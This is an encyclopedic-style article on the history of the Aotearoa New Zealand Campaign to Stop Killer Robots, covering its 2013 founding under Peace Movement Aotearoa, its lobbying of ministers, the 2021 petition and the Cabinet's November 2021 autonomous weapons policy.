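# The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots: founding, history and ties to Peace Movement Aotearoa

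## The founding of the campaign in 2013 and the organisation that runs it

The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of New Zealand non-governmental organisations (NGOs). It seeks an international treaty and a New Zealand law against weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand. The coalition started in April 2013 as the New Zealand part of an international campaign now called Stop Killer Robots. Peace Movement Aotearoa, a national peace network, has coordinated the coalition from the beginning.

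### Autonomous weapons and the case against them

Governments have no single agreed definition of an autonomous weapon system. In Newshub's *New Zealand Government pushes for international ban on 'killer robots'* (2021), Phil Twyford, then New Zealand's Minister for Disarmament and Arms Control, gave the usual working definition of a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. A person still switches the system on and sends it somewhere, but the machine then determines who or what it attacks, and when.

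NZCity's *From landmines to killer robots* (2024), a profile by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes a common way to classify such weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", a person directs the weapon to its target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon operates by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts alone. Campaigners object most to this last category, but the distinction is hard to enforce in practice. Ingvild Bode, a war studies scholar at the University of Southern Denmark, gave ABC the example of loitering munitions, small drones that circle an area, look for pre-programmed targets and fly into them. Armed forces first used them only against radar installations, but have since used them against vehicles and people in Ukraine, Syria and Libya. Bode noted that an outside observer can hardly tell whether a person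 approved a given strike.

Campaigners want to keep "meaningful human control", meaning that people should understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. According to the *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025) by Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand, this requires an operator to know what the system can and cannot do, be able to evaluate the context in which it will be used, and make a considered decision to fire instead of assuming that the technology is accurate.

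The New York-based organisation Human Rights Watch did much to popularise the term "killer robot", though writers on military robots had used it before. Some people who worry about the weapons also criticise the name. Kobi Leins, who has written a book on new war technologies and international law, told ABC that it makes people imagine sentient machines and distracts them from how the technology works. Campaigners anticipated this misunderstanding, and at the 2013 launch the roboticist Noel Sharkey stressed that these were computer-directed weapons, nothing like the self-willed machines of the *Terminator* films.

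The international campaign's launch statement set out four objections, and Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) passed them on to New Zealand readers:

- A machine lacks human judgement and cannot read context. The laws of war require attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm of an attack against its military value, and the campaign held that a fully autonomous weapon could do neither adequately.
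- Nobody would clearly answer for a wrongful killing. The commander, the programmer and the makers of the many components could each point to the others, and all of them would have less reason to protect civilians.
- Once some countries deployed such weapons, others might drop their own restraint, and an arms race would follow. Hence the wish for rules before the money and the military doctrine were in place.
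- Governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily.

Technical progress could weaken the objection about judgement more than the others. Defenders of autonomous weapons usually argue that machines will be more precise than people and will remove human error. Mary Wareham, the international campaign's first coordinator, answered in the ABC profile that governments once justified antipersonnel landmines in the same way. Her comparison is a fair warning about how such arguments get used, but it doesn't establish how accurate any particular system would be. The statement also included a moral objection that better sensors would not resolve. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield crosses a fundamental moral line. The New Zealand campaigners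 now emphasise this moral objection most. In their 2025 submission, they treated protecting people from attack by any system running on digital code or sensors as the underlying ethical point. They saw human control as partly a practical and legal way to hold someone accountable.

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that deals with particular kinds of weapon in separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block the rest. They agreed in November 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, and held their first talks in Geneva in May 2014. The campaign was pleased at the time. In *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014), the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted an encouraging precedent: a 1995 CCW protocol had banned blinding lasers before any army fielded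 them. But humanitarian disarmament, the practice of banning or limiting weapons because of the harm they do to people, has had its bigger successes outside the CCW, where states negotiated the bans on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. After eight years of inconclusive CCW talks, Human Rights Watch (2021) was urging states to negotiate outside the convention again.

### New York, London, Wellington

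Representatives of seven NGOs set up the international campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. Human Rights Watch, which published its report *Losing Humanity* on killer robots that year, provided the coordinator.

That coordinator, Mary Wareham, is a New Zealander, "a former Wellingtonian" in the words of RNZ's *Activist disappointed by stance on killer robots* (2015). Her path to the job ran through landmines. As a student activist in New Zealand in the 1990s she wrote a master's thesis on what a ban on antipersonnel mines would involve, and in 1996 she went to work for the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, where she helped Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *About us* credits her with a central role in creating and monitoring both the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions.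 (The ABC profile goes further and calls her a co-laureate of the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. The prize went to the landmine campaign and to Williams.)

Wareham had done the same work in New Zealand. A biographical note to her *New Zealand sits out killer robots debate* (2015) records that she graduated from Victoria University of Wellington and coordinated the Aotearoa New Zealand Cluster Munition Coalition. Stop Killer Robots' *New Zealand experts weigh in* (2015) adds that she also coordinated the country's Campaign Against Landmines. New Zealand therefore already had people who knew how a national coalition fits into a global one. Another New Zealander, Thomas Nash, directed Article 36, a British NGO that co-founded the international campaign.

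The campaign launched publicly on 23 April 2013, six months after the New York meeting. The day before, 60 representatives of 33 NGOs met in London to discuss the harm fully autonomous weapons might do and how to get them banned. At its launch, the campaign had 22 NGOs in ten countries. It called for a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using these weapons, through a treaty and national laws. The call for national laws meant that a New Zealand coalition could ask its own parliament for a ban, regardless of the outcome of talks in Geneva.

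Peace Movement Aotearoa announced the New Zealand campaign on the morning of 24 April, New Zealand time, the day after the launch. It named five initial supporters: the Human Rights Foundation, Pax Christi, The Peace Place, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and itself. The Women's International League also sat on the global steering committee, as did IKV Pax Christi, the Dutch counterpart of the New Zealand Catholic group. A month later the coalition wrote its first letter to the foreign minister.

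Peace Movement Aotearoa describes itself in the 2025 submission as "a founding member of the Stop Killer Robots campaign", which is too strong if taken strictly. The launch statement lists nine NGOs on the first steering committee and attributes the founding in New York to seven of them. Peace Movement Aotearoa is not among the nine, so it did not found the international campaign in the sense that Human Rights Watch or Article 36 did. It is also not among the twelve NGOs on the present steering committee, as listed in Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. However, it was running a national branch within hours of the London launch, so it was very likely among the first 22 members, and people in coalitions of this kind often use "founding member" that loosely. Its part in founding the New Zealand campaign is not in doubt, and the international campaign's 2015 article called it "co-founder and coordinator"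 of the national one.

Human Rights Watch coordinated the international campaign until 2021. Wareham stayed at Human Rights Watch and continued to work on killer robots. The ABC profile still called her global coordinator in September 2024, which was out of date.

### The member groups

The April 2013 announcement invited any NGO, community group or professional association that supported a ban to sign up by emailing Peace Movement Aotearoa with the subject line "Killer Robot Campaign support". By 23 May, the list in Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Killer Robots Campaign and the UN Human Rights Council* (2013) included a sixth name, Quaker Peace and Service.

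The coalition grew slowly after that, and Human Rights Watch counted eleven NGOs in November 2021. Christian World Service, the aid and development agency of several New Zealand churches, was one of the later members. Its national director spoke as a member when the coalition presented its petition in September 2021. In Christian World Service's *CWS supports petition to stop killer robots* (2021), he described the campaign as "ably led by Peace Movement Aotearoa". The agency also belonged to the New Zealand Cluster Munition Coalition, according to Christian World Service's *Stop Killer Robots*, so it was following the same organisers from one weapons campaign to the next.

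If none of the first six left, seven of the eleven members are known and the other four are uncertain. Two of the four may be the New Zealand Anglican Pacifist Fellowship and St Andrew's on the Terrace, a Presbyterian church in Wellington. Both would fit the coalition's profile, and both endorsed a statement by the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2023), which the national campaign endorsed separately. However, endorsing the same statement as the campaign does not make them members of it.

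The seven groups whose names are known come from the peace movement, human rights work and the churches. None is an engineering or computing body, although the 2013 invitation was open to professional associations. The international campaign, by contrast, had among its founders the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Sharkey's organisation of roboticists, ethicists and lawyers. In New Zealand, technical experts spoke as individuals. In August 2015 the *Otago Daily Times* quoted six New Zealand-based experts who favoured a ban, including Mark Sagar, who directed a laboratory at Auckland University and had won two Academy Awards, and Andrew Colarik, a defence scholar at Massey University with a degree in robotics.

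Over the same years, the international campaign grew from 22 NGOs to more than 300, in over 75 countries. New Zealand accounts for little of that total. The member list that Stop Killer Robots published when it had about 250 members has one entry for New Zealand, the national campaign, which includes its constituent groups.

### Peace Movement Aotearoa

Local and national peace groups set up Peace Movement Aotearoa in 1981, and in 1982 it became an incorporated society, the usual legal form for a New Zealand non-profit association. It calls itself the national networking peace organisation. In *NGO information for the biennial report of the UN Secretary-General* (2022), it reported that its mailing lists reach more than 150 contacts in peace, disarmament, human rights, church and social justice groups. These contacts are not members, so the figure is a better measure of the organisation's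 reach than of how many groups support it.

Peace Movement Aotearoa coordinates the New Zealand side of five global disarmament campaigns, which concern killer robots, nuclear weapons, military spending, cluster munitions and landmines. It runs the last two through one working group. It is also the New Zealand contact for international networks on explosive weapons in populated areas and on child soldiers. It coordinates a network on women, peace and security, and runs the annual White Poppy appeal, which pays for scholarships on the effects of militarism. Outside disarmament, it wrote and coordinated the *Combined NZ NGO UPR statement* in February 2024 for the UN's periodic review of New Zealand's human rights record.

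Peace Movement Aotearoa, which hosts the campaign, also helps publicise it. The campaign's first web page was on the organisation's site. News of each diplomatic meeting goes out through the organisation's general mailing list, its topic lists and seven other national and regional email lists. The organisation also briefs journalists, gives guest lectures and holds public forums. In December 2013 it brought Wareham to speak in Wellington and Auckland. When the pandemic forced its forums online, it found that it could hold more of them and include more people from more parts of the country.

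It also has a youth project, yDISARM, which worked mainly on autonomous and nuclear weapons before May 2022. Its members issued a Youth Call for Action on Autonomous Weapons in support of the coalition's petition, spoke at the online handover in September 2021, and joined a forum with Australian campaigners that December. Most of the known member groups are long-established, and yDISARM gave the campaign younger speakers it might otherwise have lacked.

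Because one busy organisation, Peace Movement Aotearoa, runs the campaign, the work moves at that organisation's pace. Scoop's *New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, a page on a New Zealand news site that publishes press releases, lists seven items under the campaign's own name between August 2018 and February 2023, with none between September 2018 and August 2020. The count is a rough measure of activity, because Peace Movement Aotearoa also published campaign material under its own name and on Facebook. Its own releases on Scoop became less frequent too, and the newest on the site's *Peace Movement Aotearoa* page dates from 1 March 2025. Six weeks after that release, it sent the UN a detailed submission on military artificial intelligence, a subject the campaign had taken up in 2023. The small number of releases suggests that few people were available to do the work, but does not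 show that the work stopped.

The New Zealand government, which the campaign lobbies, has funded part of Peace Movement Aotearoa's disarmament work since 2011 through the Disarmament Education UN Implementation Fund. It created the fund to support the activities recommended in a 2002 UN study on disarmament education. The fund's share of the cost is unclear, but a cut would affect the killer robots campaign along with the organisation's other disarmament work. There is little sign that the grant has made the organisation less critical of the government. A 2022 report by the organisation acknowledges the fund, but also criticises the "folly" of keeping armed forces in constant combat readiness and complains that the army received more than NZ$1.7 million a year from the education budget.

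### Edwina Hughes and the advisory committee

Edwina Hughes has coordinated both the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and Peace Movement Aotearoa. She spoke as the campaign's coordinator in *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*, its response to the government's new policy of November 2021, and the UN report of May 2022 lists her as Coordinator of Peace Movement Aotearoa. In that role she also sat on the international steering committee of the Global Campaign on Military Spending. It is unclear when she took up the two coordinating posts or whether she still holds them.

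In 2019 Hughes joined the Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control. Parliament created it in the 1987 act that made New Zealand a nuclear-free zone. A government minister chairs the committee and the foreign ministry provides its secretariat. Its members advise the foreign minister on disarmament and the prime minister on how the act is working. Hughes served on the committee for several years while coordinating the campaign, which was pressing the government for a policy on autonomous weapons.

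Hughes openly combined the two. In a *Space Policy Review Consultation Submission Form* filed for Peace Movement Aotearoa, she objected to the launch of United States military payloads from Rocket Lab's site at Māhia, on the North Island's east coast. She told officials that the organisation's Coordinator had already raised concerns about the launches at committee meetings, with the disarmament minister and with the foreign ministry's disarmament staff. She also complained that nobody could tell how payload approvals fitted with New Zealand's commitment to ban and regulate autonomous weapons, and alleged collusion between the responsible ministry and Rocket Lab. Her committee seat does not seem to have softened her criticism. It gave her a hearing, but whether it gave her influence is harder to establish, since no payload application had been declined by the time she wrote.

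The committee also makes grants to NGOs carrying out the 2002 UN study, as Foreign Minister Winston Peters noted when he announced its next members. The fund that supports Peace Movement Aotearoa has the same purpose. Committees normally expect members to withdraw from decisions in which they have an interest, so this does not show that Hughes had a say over her own organisation's funding. But New Zealand has few disarmament NGOs, and the people qualified to advise on such grants often apply for them too.

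Hughes left the committee at the end of its term, which the foreign ministry gave as 2022 to 2024 (MFAT, 2022). In *New Public Advisory Committee On Disarmament And Arms Control*, Peters thanked five outgoing members, including Hughes and Wareham, two of the campaign's best-known figures. The current members, listed in MFAT's *PACDAC (Public Advisory Committee on Disarmament and Arms Control)*, serve until 31 December 2027. One of them, the former disarmament ambassador Dell Higgie, joined Peace Movement Aotearoa's celebration in Wellington in January 2021, when the treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force.

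## The first seven years: asking the government for a policy, 2013–2020

When the national campaign began, New Zealand had no policy on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch reported that the government adopted one only in November 2021, when it announced that it would push for new international law. Until then, the campaign spent much of its effort asking ministers to state a position, a more basic request than a ban.

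### The letters of 2013

On 23 May 2013, a month after the launch, the campaign wrote to the foreign minister, Murray McCully. The UN Human Rights Council was about to consider a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" by Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. Heyns wanted a moratorium on these weapons until countries had agreed on rules for them. According to Peace Movement Aotearoa, the campaign asked the government to explain its policy publicly, particularly on the ethical, legal and technical concerns in the report, and to endorse Heyns's four recommendations.

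The Council held its debate on 30 May. Twenty countries responded to Heyns, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014), but New Zealand did not. McCully answered the campaign on 12 July. In the passages that Stop Killer Robots quotes, he wrote that the government had no firm policy yet but agreed that the issue merited further consideration. He said New Zealand would continue to take part in international discussions and "to develop national policy in this area".

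That sentence set no deadline and left out what the policy would contain, but Wareham cited it in 2015 and the national campaign cited it again in 2018 and 2020. In a 2019 article for Human Rights Watch, Wareham described it as a promise of "a coherent policy position", which is firmer than anything in the quoted passages. But it was fair to hold ministers to what McCully had written, and the argument was easy to accept because an MP didn't have to favour a ban to agree that the government should produce the policy it had said it was working on.

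### From a short statement to "listening mode"

New Zealand first spoke about autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 October 2013, at the UN General Assembly. Its diplomats said that governments should work with civil society on the problems new technologies raise, another remark the campaign later quoted back at them.

At the first CCW talks, in May 2014, New Zealand spoke twice. Joseph Ballard, its deputy representative to the Conference on Disarmament, gave the first statement, which the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) circulated the next day. Ballard wanted the talks to look beyond particular technologies and consider what part humans must play in decisions to use lethal force. On the last day, New Zealand's representative said that human control was a key area for future work and that there were well-founded questions about whether existing international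 law was sufficient. The representative could not give a detailed national position but promised to recommend that New Zealand support further talks.

This was modest but not unusual. Only five countries called for a ban at that meeting, and Wareham remarked on how few had developed any national policy. New Zealand's conduct a year later, however, annoyed the campaigners. At the second round, in April 2015, 32 countries spoke in the opening debate, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), and New Zealand again was not among them. Its delegation said it was in "listening mode". Seven other countries, including Chile, Denmark and Sri Lanka, gave their views on the subject for the first time.

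Wareham publicly criticised her own government, writing for Human Rights Watch (2015) that no country with similar disarmament credentials had been as quiet, "except perhaps Belgium". She had earlier classed the 2014 statement among those that did not reveal a national position, but she now used it as the standard her government had failed to meet.

Wareham suggested two explanations, both as questions, and offered no evidence that either had affected the government. One was a shortage of diplomats. In 2011 the government had abolished the post of disarmament minister and brought the disarmament ambassador home to Wellington, which left a single diplomat in Geneva to cover disarmament. The other was a visit in March 2015 by Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who argues that well-designed military robots could behave more ethically than soldiers. Arkin's visit seems the weaker explanation.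 He had told the 2014 meeting that a ban would be premature but that he supported a moratorium, so a government that agreed with him would still have had a position to state.

McCully's office answered RNZ briefly in May and gave a fuller answer in August for Munro's *Machine Gunners*, an *Otago Daily Times* feature. A spokesman said that the technology did not yet exist, and that New Zealand would develop a position "in concert with other governments" once the international community had a clearer idea of the weapons' likely impact and how to distinguish automated weapons from autonomous ones.

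In its release for the 2014 talks, the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had also stated that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. While McCully's office treated this as a reason to wait, the campaign treated it as the reason to act, because it wanted the weapons banned before they were developed.

Autonomous weapons were genuinely difficult to define. An automated weapon reacts in a fixed way to a trigger, while an autonomous one has more freedom to choose its target, and many systems fall somewhere between. The United States told the 2014 meeting that there were "no clean dividing lines", and France thought it too early to write a definition. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the 2015 meeting that autonomy was straightforward to define and that definitions should not hold up an agreement. Even if Russell was too optimistic, New Zealand could have stated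 a view on human control without settling the definition first, as many countries at that meeting did. Waiting for international clarity also had an obvious weakness, because that clarity depends on governments stating their views.

### Forums, experts and releases

The campaign had few ways to press its case besides publicity and meetings. After CCW members agreed to hold talks, the international campaign encouraged its national branches to lobby at home. The New Zealand branch was among the first to act, with Wareham's public talks in December 2013. Campaigners in Norway followed in January 2014, and campaigners in Ireland and Canada in April.

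In August 2015 Peace Movement Aotearoa held a forum in Wellington that covered autonomous weapons, among other subjects. The speakers included Marnie Lloydd of the New Zealand Red Cross and Thomas Nash of Article 36. A few weeks earlier, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists had published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and the letter had led the *Otago Daily Times* to look for local opinion.

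Stop Killer Robots counted all six experts in the resulting article as supporters of a pre-emptive ban, which goes further than their quoted words. Mark Sagar, who was building a computer simulation of a baby, called killer robots "a stupid and dangerous idea", and the Dunedin robotics enthusiast Paul Campbell was nearly as blunt. The others gave reasons for worry without asking for a treaty. Charles Pigden, a philosopher at the University of Otago, argued that a machine that could tell legitimate targets from innocent people would probably need something like free will, and that its makers could then not count on it to obey. Colin Gavaghan, also at Otago, shared the campaign's fear that such weapons would make war easier, but thought robot patrols might massacre fewer civilians because they would feel no anger or desire for revenge. Andrew Colarik of Massey University expected most armed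 forces to avoid such weapons because commanders like to know who is accountable.

Robert Patman, a professor of politics at the University of Otago, doubted that governments would reach agreement if left to themselves, but thought that public pressure across borders might eventually force them to.

By 2018 New Zealand's position had become hard to classify. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) grouped countries by their positions after the April talks in Geneva: 32 wanted to negotiate new international law, about a dozen opposed it, and 26 sought a ban. New Zealand attended the talks but appears on none of the three lists.

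The national campaign put out two releases that year, each tied to an event overseas. The release of 27 August, published on Scoop as *Killer robots*, came out hours before another round of talks opened in Geneva. In it the campaign asked New Zealand to back treaty negotiations starting in 2019 and to develop national policy leading to a law. The campaign also had a new ally in the AI Forum of New Zealand, a group of the country's artificial intelligence companies and researchers. In May the forum had recommended that the government review its position and consider taking a leading role in pushing for a treaty. In July the parliament of Belgium, the only country Wareham had thought might be as quiet as New Zealand in 2015, had passed a resolution in favour of a prohibition.

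The second release followed a European Parliament vote on 12 September, when members backed a resolution for an international ban by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Two days later, the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Killer robot ban* (2018) urged the New Zealand government to follow. The vote did not bind European governments. Belgium, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, all EU members at the time, were on Wareham's list of states opposed to new law.

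In February 2018 Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern restored the post of disarmament minister and gave it to Winston Peters, who was also foreign minister. This weakened one of the explanations Wareham had given in 2015, because New Zealand now had a disarmament minister but still had no policy on killer robots.

### The 2019 tour and the select committee

Wareham returned in April 2019 for the campaign's largest speaking tour of the period. The AI Forum's *Humanitarian Disarmament*, a page advertising the events, lists an NGO briefing in Christchurch on 16 April and public events in Dunedin on 17 April, Wellington on 1 May and Auckland on 3 May. Christian World Service hosted the briefing, and university departments hosted or co-hosted the public events, including information science and computer science in Dunedin. The AI Forum supported an international ban, and by August 2020 the coalition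 listed it among ten supporting organisations. Having a technology body alongside the churches and peace groups made it harder to dismiss the campaign as hostile to the technology itself.

The government's position was also becoming clearer, and the campaign disliked it. Peters wrote to the campaign on 16 April that "international law already sets limits" on these weapons, and that New Zealand would use existing law to ensure meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's 2020 country report cites a New Zealand statement in Geneva in 2017 for the same words, so Peters was probably repeating an established line. At the CCW talks in March 2019, according to Wareham's article for Human Rights Watch, New Zealand had taken the view that countries could develop and use such weapons if the weapons passed a legal review and their users obeyed the law. It had not commented on a proposal by Austria,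 Brazil and Chile to negotiate a binding treaty on human control.

Wareham's article appeared soon after the Christchurch mosque shootings of 15 March. She compared the government's inaction on autonomous weapons with earlier governments' failure to make the gun law changes that an official review had recommended in 1997. She acknowledged that the weapons were completely different. The comparison is also limited because the 1997 reviewers were dealing with guns that people already had, whereas Wareham said in an interview for RNZ's *Deadly tech* (2019) that full autonomy was still on the horizon.

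On 2 May the Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee, a select committee of MPs, held a briefing on killer robots. RNZ's *MPs urged to take strong stance on killer robots* (2019) reports that Wareham asked New Zealand to lead negotiations on a treaty clearly prohibiting the weapons. Foreign ministry officials replied that international law already banned them implicitly. They said they were pushing to make the ban explicit, but countries found it hard to agree on definitions. Newshub's *Winston Peters called upon to lead war against killer robots* (2019) adds that the ministry did not want to push too hard for a ban yet, because it hoped to bring along as many countries as possible. Wareham called the position "meek and timid, weak and insufficient".

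The officials' answer is hard to reconcile with what New Zealand had reportedly argued in Geneva five weeks earlier. If the law already bans these weapons, none of them should pass a legal review. The officials may have meant that a weapon outside human control would always fail one. But each country reviews its own weapons, which is the real source of the disagreement with the campaign. A government that trusts existing law is relying on every other government to read it as strictly as it does. Pakistan had argued in 2014 that such reviews are unilateral and that the problem needs rules all countries share.

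Wareham wanted Peters to lead an international effort, because she knew of no other country with a dedicated disarmament minister. Peters complained to a reporter that nobody had asked him yet, and declined to answer off the cuff on such a serious matter. Defence Minister Ron Mark disliked the idea of machines making life-or-death decisions and believed the government did too. He then wondered aloud what counted as an autonomous killing device, given that New Zealanders could already buy some for pest control. David Seymour, leader of the small ACT party, joked that Peters would not know how to switch a killer robot on or off.

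The national campaign later reported that committee members had repeatedly urged New Zealand to take a principled position. This is not in the two news reports, so the campaign is the only source for it. If its account is right, the campaigners had persuaded some MPs before any minister.

### The 2020 election

Fifteen months later nothing had changed, and the campaign appealed to voters. On 11 August 2020, ahead of that year's general election, it used the new Human Rights Watch report to compare New Zealand with other countries. Of the 97 countries that had publicly discussed the weapons since 2013, 30 sought a ban. New Zealand had attended all eight CCW meetings on the subject but had not spoken in support of the states that wanted new law. This is hard to reconcile with the officials' assurance in 2019 that they were pushing for an explicit prohibition.

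The figure of 30 countries slightly overstated support for a ban, because it included China, which wanted to ban only the use of the weapons and not their development or production. None of New Zealand's closest security partners (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States) was among the 30, and two-thirds of the 97 countries had not asked for a ban. The campaign had stronger evidence for its other comparison, that most of the 97 wanted some kind of new treaty to keep human control over the use of force.

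It suggested that voters question the parties on two priorities: that New Zealand develop a national policy leading to a law against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, and that it fully support an immediate start to treaty negotiations. The Covid-19 pandemic had just delayed the year's first CCW meeting on the weapons, which was to be held in Geneva.

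## The petition to Parliament and the government's 2021 policy

After the general election of October 2020, Phil Twyford of the Labour Party replaced Winston Peters as disarmament minister. The campaign spent the next two years taking a petition through Parliament. During the first year, Twyford and his officials also worked on the policy that Murray McCully had mentioned in 2013. The government eventually agreed to seek a treaty but did not adopt the campaign's proposal for a New Zealand law.

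### A petition with two requests

The campaign launched its "Act Now on Killer Robots" petition on 10 December 2020, Human Rights Day. It asked the House of Representatives to pass a law against developing, producing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems in New Zealand, and to urge the government to support negotiations on a new treaty. The treaty would prohibit such weapons to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

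Parliament could grant the first request by itself, but the government handles treaty negotiations, so MPs could only press it on the second. The campaign had also raised its demands since August, when it asked voters to press for a national policy that would lead to a law. Now it asked for the law directly. Parliament does not have to legislate in response to a petition, but a select committee considers it, so the campaign could expect some answer from MPs.

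Campaigners had more than nine months to collect signatures. During that period, in June 2021, Jeremy Moses of the University of Canterbury and Edwina Hughes gave an online public talk on the difficulties of regulating the weapons, advertised in the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Next Disarm Kōrero* (2021) (kōrero is Māori for a talk or discussion). The campaign gave no signature total when it recounted the petition's history in December 2022, so the petition is a poor measure of public support.

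A Covid-19 lockdown forced the campaign to hold the handover online, according to its notice on Scoop. Twyford received the petition over Zoom on 29 September 2021, and it went to Parliament the next day. The speakers included young people from yDISARM and Murray Overton, national director of Christian World Service. In the text of his speech, published by Christian World Service (2021), Overton argued that there were "already too many ways to kill and maim people". He cited world military spending of nearly US$2 trillion the previous year and the agency's work with partners in places such as Palestine and South Sudan. He also noted that the World Council of Churches, to which the agency's partner churches belong, supported a pre-emptive ban.

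### Twyford's consultations

By the time of the handover, Twyford had been consulting on a policy for months. Human Rights Watch listed meetings with New Zealand's main allies, speeches at universities around the country, an expert symposium in April 2021 and a "dialogue" at Parliament in August. Speakers from the New Zealand Red Cross and Human Rights Watch took part in the dialogue. When the Delta variant of the coronavirus reached New Zealand, the consultation moved to webinars and included a session for young people. Twyford also led a separate discussion. Victoria University of Wellington's *Working together for disarmament* advertised it on the grounds that young New Zealanders' views on disarmament were "not well known".

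In *Peace-loving Professor Pans Parliamentarian for Lukewarm Take on KILLER ROBOTS*, Currie (2021) reported for the student magazine *Critic* on a lecture at the University of Otago in May. Twyford told the audience that the government opposed all autonomous weapons in principle but had to compromise in reality, although there was "a line which shouldn't be crossed". When *Critic* asked about disarmament within New Zealand, Twyford answered that "my role is purely international" and that nobody in government was rethinking the country's need for armed forces.

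The foreign ministry, MFAT, commissioned a survey that year to inform the policy, as its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* records. The polling company Colmar Brunton questioned 2,000 people, and 72 percent opposed the use of autonomous weapons. Opposition was higher among women (81 percent) than men (62 percent). According to Human Rights Watch, opponents also outnumbered supporters in every age group, ethnic group and region, and at every level of income and education.

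Opposition seems to have been somewhat stronger in New Zealand than in other countries. Stop Killer Robots reported that 62 percent opposed the weapons in a 2020 Ipsos poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, up from 56 percent in 2017. The comparison is rough, because most people have thought little about the subject and the wording of the question can easily sway them. But the New Zealand survey came from a government ministry, so it was hard for anyone in government to dismiss the result as campaign material.

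In August 2021 scholars from the University of Canterbury argued in The Conversation that the main obstacles were "politics and economics", not public opinion. The United States and Australia were investing heavily in military robotics and artificial intelligence, and they wanted systems that would let allied forces coordinate on the battlefield. If New Zealand led a movement to ban or regulate those systems, its forces might lose their place in joint exercises. New Zealand's own technology sector was the second problem, because its work on computer vision, robotics or swarms of machines could end up in weapons built elsewhere, and a broad law might also hold back profitable civilian research.

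The scholars found little evidence that public opinion would sway the government from its "conservative and watchful position". The government changed its position within four months, sooner than they had expected. However, they had correctly identified two obstacles, and Twyford designed the policy around both.

### What the Cabinet committee agreed

The Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee, with Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern in the chair, approved the policy on 16 November 2021. Twyford announced it on 30 November. The minute, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), sets out what the ministers agreed to do:

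- advocate a legally binding instrument with new rules and limits on developing and using autonomous weapons, while also supporting interim steps such as guidelines, declarations or norms;
- pursue an express prohibition on systems "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements";
- pursue controls on all other autonomous weapons, so that people keep sufficient control or oversight throughout a weapon's lifecycle;
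- support stronger reviews of the legality of new weapons;
- seek a more ambitious mandate for the CCW's expert group at the convention's review conference that December, and stay open to progress in other forums;
- try to lead in building a coalition of states, experts and civil society groups.

In 2019 the government relied on existing law and on countries' legal reviews of their own weapons. In 2021 the ministers saw "an urgent need to agree new and adequate rules". They kept the reviews but no longer relied on them alone.

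Human Rights Watch called the policy a decision "to commit to a ban", but that describes only part of it. The ministers treated autonomy as a spectrum, from existing systems they considered acceptable to future weapons that would operate completely outside human control. They wanted to ban weapons toward the far end and regulate the rest. They also noted that some autonomous weapons offered military benefits and that New Zealand's close military partners were pursuing them. One stated purpose of the new rules was to make those benefits achievable, which campaigners would not have proposed. The minute does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control".

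Twyford began his announcement, which Inside Government reprinted, with the moral case, calling a future in which machines decide to take human lives "abhorrent and inconsistent with New Zealand's interests and values". He also promised that the policy would preserve "interoperability with key defence partners", meaning that New Zealand's forces could operate alongside theirs, and leave the technology sector free to develop AI for peaceful purposes. The Canterbury scholars had raised both concerns. In the campaign's response the same day, Hughes praised "the effort put into securing all-of-government and tech industry agreement". That agreement probably depended on the compromises the campaign objected to.

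### How much the campaign moved the government

Human Rights Watch wrote that the decision came "after eight years of pressure" from the New Zealand wing of the campaign. Human Rights Watch was a member of the international campaign and had coordinated it until that year, so it was in effect praising its own colleagues. Its statement shows only that the pressure came before the decision. Stop Killer Robots also applauded "the long standing efforts by campaigners in New Zealand".

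Twyford, who had less reason to flatter the campaign, credited the international campaign with "tireless work" in arguing for action and also thanked everyone who had taken part in the consultations. He did not mention the New Zealand coalition separately. He may have meant to include it, since it was the international campaign's local branch, but his words are better evidence for the influence of the worldwide effort than for that of the group in Wellington. *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots* (2021), RNZ's report on the announcement, does not mention the campaign.

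The petition came too late to be the origin of the policy. It reached Parliament less than seven weeks before the ministers approved the policy, and no MP had yet held a hearing on it. By then the government had held the symposium, surveyed the public and signalled its support for new law in a disarmament strategy published earlier in 2021. The petition may still have added urgency, because Twyford knew for most of the year that it was coming.

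The change of minister fits the dates better. The campaign had made much the same request since 2013 and had received noncommittal answers from McCully and then Peters. Twyford replaced Peters, and the government had a policy about a year later. Human Rights Watch itself said Twyford deserved credit "for driving the policy development process forward". Other governments were also moving towards new law, which made it easier for New Zealand to join them.

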